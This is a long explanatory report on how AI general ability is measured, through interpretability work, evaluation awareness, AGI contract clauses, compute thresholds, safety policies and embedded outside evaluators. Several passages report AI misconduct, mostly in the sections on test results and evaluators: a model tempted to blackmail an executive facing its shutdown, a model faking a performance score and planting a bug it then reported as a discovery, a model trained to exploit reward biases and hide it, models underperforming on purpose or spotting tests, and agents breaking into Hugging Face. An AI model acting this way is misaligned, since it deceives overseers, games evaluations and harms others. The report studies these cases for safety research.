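Haiku evidently hasn't stored a separate answer for each of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so its method seems at least partly general. The second path does resemble a table of remembered results, with at most 100 entries for the pairs of last digits, but children who add on paper rely on a memorised table of much the same size. Lindsey and colleagues also found the last-digit features active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as journal citations, where one can predict the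 year by adding the volume number to the year before the first volume appeared. Memorised answers to written sums wouldn't explain why the same features are active there.

The circuit also suggests where the method would fail. Two paths like these give the right answer only if the rough estimate is off by less than 5. That is feasible when the total is 95, but for eight-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to within 5 in a hundred million. So if the circuit works as described here, Haiku would need another mechanism to add long numbers. Someone who knew only that it gets two-digit sums right would have no reason to expect this. A test on longer numbers could check the prediction.

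When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They found no sign of this in the circuit. Haiku presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and separately learned to add in whatever way made its predictions more accurate. So testers can't learn a model's method just by asking it. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that people have a milder form of the same problem, because they often invent reasons for choices whose real causes they don't know.

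Interpretability can go further with a small enough network. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a model only to add, then verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases such as 99,999 + 1, where a carry has to pass through every digit. Nothing close to this exists for a commercial language model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

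### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and could predict where they would be, decades before Isaac Newton explained why. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Both men's laws predict orbits, but only Newton's also covers a falling apple.

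Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a model resembles after it has learned to predict orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary motion until its predictions were very accurate. Then they trained it on a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A few examples are compatible with many different laws, so the law a model infers depends on what it has already learned. They call this test an inductive bias probe. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics in order to predict orbits, those few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces correctly.

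The model predicted the forces incorrectly. Vafa and colleagues looked for the law behind its force predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, and the formula they found made no physical sense. A tester who had looked only at the predicted orbits would have had no reason to suspect this.

The method is limited because it examines what a model learns next rather than what is inside it. The law of gravity could in principle be present in a form that brief training fails to bring out. The failure may also be due to how the model was built. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that restricting a transformer's view to a planet's most recent positions leads it to represent forces. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit a curve to it, but one that sees only the last few positions does better by working out which way the planet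 is being pulled.

In experiments with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues also found that models scoring higher on their probe did better after further training on new tasks that depend on the state of the board. This matters for measuring general ability because it connects how a model has learned with its performance on tasks it had not yet been trained on.

### Is a test result genuine?

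Developers have begun to look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's activations to find out whether it has distorted a result. In the system cards for its models since Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly reported that models sometimes show internal signs of recognising a test without mentioning it, and that suppressing these signs can make the models behave worse.

Gurnee and colleagues describe one such experiment, which used a well-known test of whether an AI assistant will blackmail a company executive. The assistant has access to the company's email and learns that the executive plans to shut it down that day and that he is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything, the researchers could read words such as "leverage" and "survival" from its activations, as well as "fake" and "fictional".

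Researchers chose a list of words that indicate an artificial situation and removed the corresponding directions from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of runs containing a statement that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The number of runs with a blackmail attempt rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%.

If we take these figures at face value, recognising the test was part of the reason the model originally scored zero, but not the main reason. The model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

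Nanda, who now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests in his commentary on the paper that removing these directions may simply prevent the model from writing words such as "test", which could change its behaviour because what a model writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. He still expects that the removal really makes blackmail more likely, because the model never attempted it before the change, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. Gurnee and colleagues also picked the words for this experiment from the same six versions of the scenario on which they measured the effect, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests.

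Looking inside a model can also help testers notice cheating. In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that contained the score instead. While it typed the false values, the researchers could read the word "manipulation" from its activations. In another case, the model failed to find a bug, so it planted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in its activations when it changed its plan, before it had written anything about deception.

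Nobody knows how often such words appear when nothing is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a model recognises the test in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those runs and 10% of the others. The tester gets 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the warnings are correct. Nanda expects many false positives. He would use the method to suggest explanations for an investigator to check by other means, and says that a silent sign of recognition would raise his own estimate by "a moderate amount".

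The absence of warning signs is even weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model could carry out a well-practised behaviour without any of the activity their method detects. A model altered so that it no longer recognises a test also differs from the model the company will release, so its results can help testers interpret the original score but can't simply replace it.

### A workspace inside language models

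The most ambitious hope is that research on models' internals will supply the missing theory of cognition. The best candidate so far is the main claim of Gurnee and colleagues, published by Anthropic in July 2026, that language models have developed something like a global workspace.

The idea comes from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains in its summary for general readers that we don't notice most of what our brains do, such as adjusting posture. We can describe, hold in mind and reason with only a small part of the information in the brain. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain this, and Dehaene and Naccache helped develop it. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and we can use information in these ways when the brain broadcasts it to all of them.

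To look for something similar in a model, Gurnee and colleagues started with information that the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation in one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. The effect differs from one text to another, so they average it over 1,000 texts. The average is a matrix, J, and the reading for an activation h is

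lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the matrix the model uses to convert its final layer into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that a few of these directions can make up the J-space.

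The model could have used quite different parts to say a word and to reason with the idea behind it. Most of the experiments test whether it uses the same parts for both.

- **Report.** Asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token, it said "Rugby". In a larger version of the experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside moved the new word into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest, which was over 90% of the representation, did so 5% of the time.
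- **Control.** Told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence correctly. Meanwhile "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.
- **Reasoning.** Swaps like the one from spider to ant gave the answer that fits the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.
- **Broadcast.** A single swap from France to China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

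The workspace must also exclude most processing. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the J-space contained no numbers. When someone asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there. Changing them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same change did not affect where it broke the lines.

### What such a theory could do for testing

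A theory of cognition should show which tasks depend on the same process. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of this kind by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token in Sonnet 4.5 and testing the model on fourteen tasks. Its scores hardly changed on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), finding the odd one out, judging sentiment, or answering questions by copying a phrase from a passage. It scored well below the much smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, writing sonnets, and questions that require an unspoken intermediate step.

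If this holds up, a high MMLU score is weak evidence of how well a model can hold an idea in mind and use it for something new, even if the two rise together across models because larger models are better at both. A correlation between test scores can't show whether two abilities share a mechanism or both improve with model size, but researchers can test this by removing one mechanism and seeing which scores drop. The damaged model also did much better on grade-school maths problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it could store intermediate results in its written output.

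Some of the theory's predictions have also come true. Dehaene and Naccache suggested tests they use on people, including one that compares naming something with deliberately avoiding it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about croissants and the Louvre and asked it to name either the country the passage suggested or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different country. We would expect this if the model needs the workspace to suppress an automatic answer. Cronbach and Meehl also asked for this kind of evidence in construct validation, where a theory agrees with results it wasn't based on.

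Another prediction was that changing what a model would say if interrupted also changes how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty whenever someone paused its work and asked. They tested, without any pauses, how it reported on work in which an agent had faked a bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose back to 0.22 when they removed the ethics-related directions that the training had strengthened. Nanda admires the experiment but thinks other theories of how models work could also have inspired it, so he considers it weak evidence for this one.

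### Objections to the workspace

Dehaene and Naccache are enthusiastic about the parallel with their theory but list several differences. One is that the brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals around in loops, whereas a language model passes them through its layers in one direction for each token. They accept that going through many layers, or writing many tokens, may partly make up for the lack of loops.

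They also wanted to see "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing switch in the brain when something enters the workspace. In reply, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a mathematical blend of two country names. Activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled sharply on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache are less certain about capacity. About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many of the 25 are aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once.

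Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study AI consciousness make a more fundamental objection in the same collection of commentaries. They distinguish three claims: that models have some specially accessible representations, that these form a single unified stream, and that the stream works like the workspace in the neuroscientific theory. They think the evidence for the first is strong, are unconvinced by the second, and note that nobody has found the separate processors that the third requires. The J-lens selects directions that affect later output, so it would be less surprising if those directions were unusually influential, even if they had little else in common.

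The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate, so a reading that contains "dog", "man" and "bites" doesn't indicate who bites whom.

The findings come from a company studying its own models, so replication matters. Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. The experiments across languages worked, swapping a word had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in his own experiments or to a weaker model. In questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. That could happen if the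 directions for, say, France and Paris were related, without the model reasoning from one to the other. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this explanation for Claude, where the intermediate swap takes effect in earlier layers than the answer swap. Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives an approximate view of it, but he offers no opinion on whether this memory amounts to a global workspace.

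Even if every objection were wrong, the theory would cover only one part of cognition. It would explain why some tasks go together, but not how the model acquires new skills, plans over weeks or decides when to get help. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict whether a given task will need the workspace. They suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't need it, but then "flexible tasks need the workspace" would be true by definition. The theory also doesn't rank models. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 all have a workspace by these criteria, and the swaps in the reasoning experiment work equally often in Sonnet and Opus. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on whether a model has experiences.

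### The microprocessor problem

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors at every moment.

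Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time to see what stopped working, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Some removals stopped only one of the games. A transistor does something very basic, and one game may happen to need it when the others don't, so a neuroscientist who concluded that these were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, studied the wiring, and searched for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure in the data but nothing close to an engineer's account of how the chip processes information.

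The same criticism applies to the damaged version of Sonnet 4.5, since removing a part may make a task fail for reasons that have little to do with the part's function. The swaps are harder to dismiss, because replacing spider with ant produced a specific new answer that the researchers had predicted. The transistor experiments had no comparable result. Swaps identify what information a model is using, but Nanda points out that this usually doesn't show how the model computed it. For example, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 as Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but not how it added 4 and 17.

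Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders was also discouraging. In March 2025 Nanda's team reported that simple probes on the raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than the autoencoders' features did, particularly for kinds of request absent from the training data. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. Later that year it announced a more pragmatic approach: researchers would choose a practical problem and judge their methods by measurable progress on it, instead of aiming to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda still calls sparse autoencoders useful but flawed, and he rates the J-lens about the same.

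Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. As part of his evidence, he described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it, some using interpretability.

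Later work supports part of his case. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared in a comparison model without the flaw. Nanda was impressed, but warned that a single flaw created by training may be unusually easy to find.

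Finding a flaw is also a different task from measuring general ability. A doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan but can't tell from it how intelligent the patient is. No one has yet shown how to infer a model's level of general ability from its internal features, and identifying more features wouldn't be enough. Researchers would have to measure something inside many models, use it to predict how those models will do on unfamiliar tasks, and show that the predictions are more accurate than ones based on test scores alone. Vafa and colleagues have come closest, with small models and one board game.

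## How do laws, contracts and company policies set limits without an agreed definition?

Nobody can yet determine a model's general ability from its test scores or internal features, but lawmakers and companies have still had to set limits. Every limit needs a trigger, a fact or decision that brings a duty or right into force. Four kinds are in use: a defined term, such as AGI in a contract; the amount of computing used to train a model; a capability threshold for a specific danger; and the verdict of an institution, such as an outside auditor.

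### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to it. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this clause through the companies' public statements. At first, the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which described systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when a system met that definition, even though OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that one had.

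A 2023 agreement was more concrete. The Information reported in December 2024, as Willison recounts, that under the agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the reported test was about the ability to generate profits, someone would still have had to make a forecast. The test also depended on market conditions. Suppose two companies build identical systems that can do any office job. If one has no competitors and makes $100 billion in profit, while the other is in a price war and sells at cost, only the first has AGI by this test.

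In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its licence for models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before. The announcement did not specify the panel's members or criteria. The terms also subjected Microsoft's models to compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI itself before a declaration.

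The AGI clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

Just over four months later, OpenAI's president said he personally thought GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the panel's decision. Those payments no longer depend on the date of AGI under the April terms.

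Microsoft and OpenAI, with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, tried a declaration, a profit figure and a panel before settling for dates and a cap. Their experience shows that a definition of AGI in a contract should meet two requirements. Neither side should control whether the condition is met, which rules out a declaration by OpenAI, and both should be able to predict roughly how a dispute would end, which is hard if nobody knows the panel's criteria. Their experience doesn't show that no definition could work, because the April deal changed several other things at once and either company may simply have traded the clause for something it wanted more.

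### Counting operations

A law can't replace the definition with a date, because it has to single out some models and leave others alone. Legislators have mostly done this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations.

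A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Operation counts are also on a ratio scale, unlike any score for reasoning ability.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model in the example falls just short, but training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold. Its developer would then have two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer would also have to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and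 protect the model against theft.

Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users, and can amend the threshold without a new Act.

The Act also defines which models count as general-purpose. Its definition refers to "significant generality" and to competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, which is close to the usual idea of AGI without the human standard. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The guidelines make an exception for narrow models, such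 as one that was trained with 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech. The compute threshold is therefore enough to classify most models, but someone has to judge the generality of the rest.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in 2025 had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs.

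A revenue threshold spares universities and small companies the paperwork, but it leaves a gap because revenue has little to do with what a model can do. A start-up with plenty of investors' money and almost no sales could train the most capable model in the country without having to publish a safety framework.

The more serious weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability changes. Suppose that in 2024 it took 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model that could give dangerous help with some kind of attack, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. By 2027 a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, and the presumption would not apply to it.

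It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. A single threshold can't catch both a fixed danger and the most advanced models for long. To keep catching a fixed danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve. But if the aim is to catch the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, it may have to rise, because developers keep using more compute and a threshold that once caught a handful of models will eventually catch dozens.

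Computation at the time of use also weakens legal thresholds based on training compute. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. The trained model was the same, so a law that counts training operations would have treated both settings alike.

A compute threshold works better as a filter than as a measure of danger. Regulators can use it early and with little effort to identify the few developers they should look at. A harmless model above the threshold mostly creates extra paperwork, but regulators need another way to detect a dangerous model below it, perhaps a small one trained on biological data.

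### Thresholds for particular dangers

The large developers' safety policies base their thresholds on the harm a model could do, not on whether it is generally intelligent. They require safeguards if a model could give someone substantial help with a specific kind of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation.

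Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help expert teams make novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

There is a reason for where CB-1 is set, unlike a percentile or a count of tasks passed. Many more people have a science degree than have the skills to make a biological weapon, so a model that supplies the missing skills increases the number of people who could attempt one. CB-1 and CB-2 are not two points on one scale of ability. A model might help beginners a great deal by explaining published methods and spotting their mistakes, but be no use to an expert. How far a model is past CB-1 is therefore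 a poor guide to how close it is to CB-2.

It can still be unclear whether a model "significantly" helps someone make a weapon. Suppose 50 students attempt a harmless stand-in for one step of making a weapon, using only the internet, and 2 succeed. Another 50 students also have the model, and 8 succeed. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 9% of such trials. A larger trial would make it clearer whether the effect is real, but somebody would still have to decide whether going from 4% to 16% on one step counts as significant help with the whole weapon.

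Developers can apply safeguards before they are sure that a model has reached a dangerous level, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. This approach doesn't work for dangers that the policy doesn't list.

A company's policy also determines what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and the company can change that policy. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its response to a dangerous ability therefore depends partly on its rivals' progress.

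A company can reasonably argue that it should pause only when it has a significant lead. If it stops and the others carry on, the danger may arrive at almost the same time, with the careful company no longer at the front. But if three developers are within a month of each other and all follow this rule, none of them will pause, even if all three agree that their models have crossed the threshold.

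The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, so it matters more that the reports are accurate. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report with access to a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

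### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary steps and a sign that there would be no government regulation for now. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". These pledges apply whatever level a system has reached, so no one has to define superintelligence to follow them.

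The companies were under pressure after a series of incidents, above all the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model (one that doesn't do what its developers intend) might cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in them. The paper proposes putting evaluators inside the company with an employee's access.

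Access doesn't guarantee useful results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure them once companies grant it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives reason to doubt that the results will be useful. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. A company can report good results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on them. Financial auditors, by comparison, check accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write.

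Companies have started several evaluation arrangements since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

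| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
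| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records of the run | Subject to redactions |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Only results on released models |
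| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Interpretability researchers on site | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

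OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects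 to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the promise remains unkept but welcomes the programme because the four assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to someone from Apollo Research that a monitor was off for a week during training. Under their agreement, Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. OpenAI must formally confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so a reader would learn that something was missing but not what it was. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

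Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This limit matters to the case for embedding because work on internal models may be the most important part of what Transluce does if the worst risks arise before release. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than management will see them. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused.

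METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was separate from these embedded arrangements, but it gives an idea of what the public can expect. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it can't judge whether METR chose the best one.

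Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money.

An evaluator with a bad finding can mostly only publish it and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act. Courts have more power. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge can hear that case without deciding how intelligent OpenAI's models are, but only because the incidents have already happened.

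## How should decisions be made when the measurements are uncertain?

A company has to decide whether to release a model before any incident has happened, using test results that may be wrong. How much a result should reassure the company depends on how often the test is wrong, how common dangerous models are, and how long it will be until the next test.

### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose 1,000 models take a test for a dangerous ability, and 5% of them are past the threshold at which they need safeguards. The test catches 90% of these models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

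| | Test flags the model | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the threshold | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Below the threshold | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models are past the threshold, so a flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous. Of the 860 models that pass, 5 are past the threshold, so a model that passes has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous.

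Now suppose the test catches only 50% of the dangerous models, because the testers put too little work into elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) or because some models underperform on purpose. Then 25 dangerous models pass, and a model that passes has a 25 in 880 chance, or 2.8%, of being dangerous. The testers wouldn't notice anything wrong. They would see 120 flags instead of 140 and might conclude that models had become safer.

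The 5% chance before testing is also a guess. It might be right for an ordinary model but much too low for one more capable than any before it. A pass is less reassuring for such a model, which is the kind people worry about most. If the chance before testing is 50%, a pass still leaves a 10% chance with the good test and a 36% chance with the bad one.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's, but a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

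Whether 2.8% is too high depends on what is at stake. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the safeguard is worth its cost when

p × L > C

At 32%, the loss has to be about three times the cost of the safeguard to justify using it. At 2.8% it has to be 35 times the cost, and at 0.6%, 172 times. A serious attack on a power grid could easily cost 172 times as much as a few weeks of extra security work, so a model can pass its test and still need the safeguard. The rule assumes that the safeguard always works and that people can put a price on the loss, which is hard for something like a pandemic.

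### Growth between tests

METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months. If a company tests its models every six months, the horizon grows between tests by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

Suppose a company's policy requires safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. If the current model measures 15 hours, its successor could reach 42 hours, 2.8 times as long, before the next test. To be safe, the company has to act at about 14 hours (40/2.8), which leaves a safety margin of about 26 hours.

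With monthly tests, the company could wait until the horizon reached about 34 hours. Faster progress would force it to act earlier: if the horizon doubled every two months, it would grow eightfold in six months, and the company would have to act at 5 hours. Thorough assessments also take time. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic, and a horizon that doubles every four months would grow by more than half in that time.

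This margin covers growth but not measurement error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a model with that result might already be past 40 hours. The company could avoid missing such a model by acting on the top of the interval, but it would then put safeguards on many models that don't need them.

### OpenAI acts before it has proof

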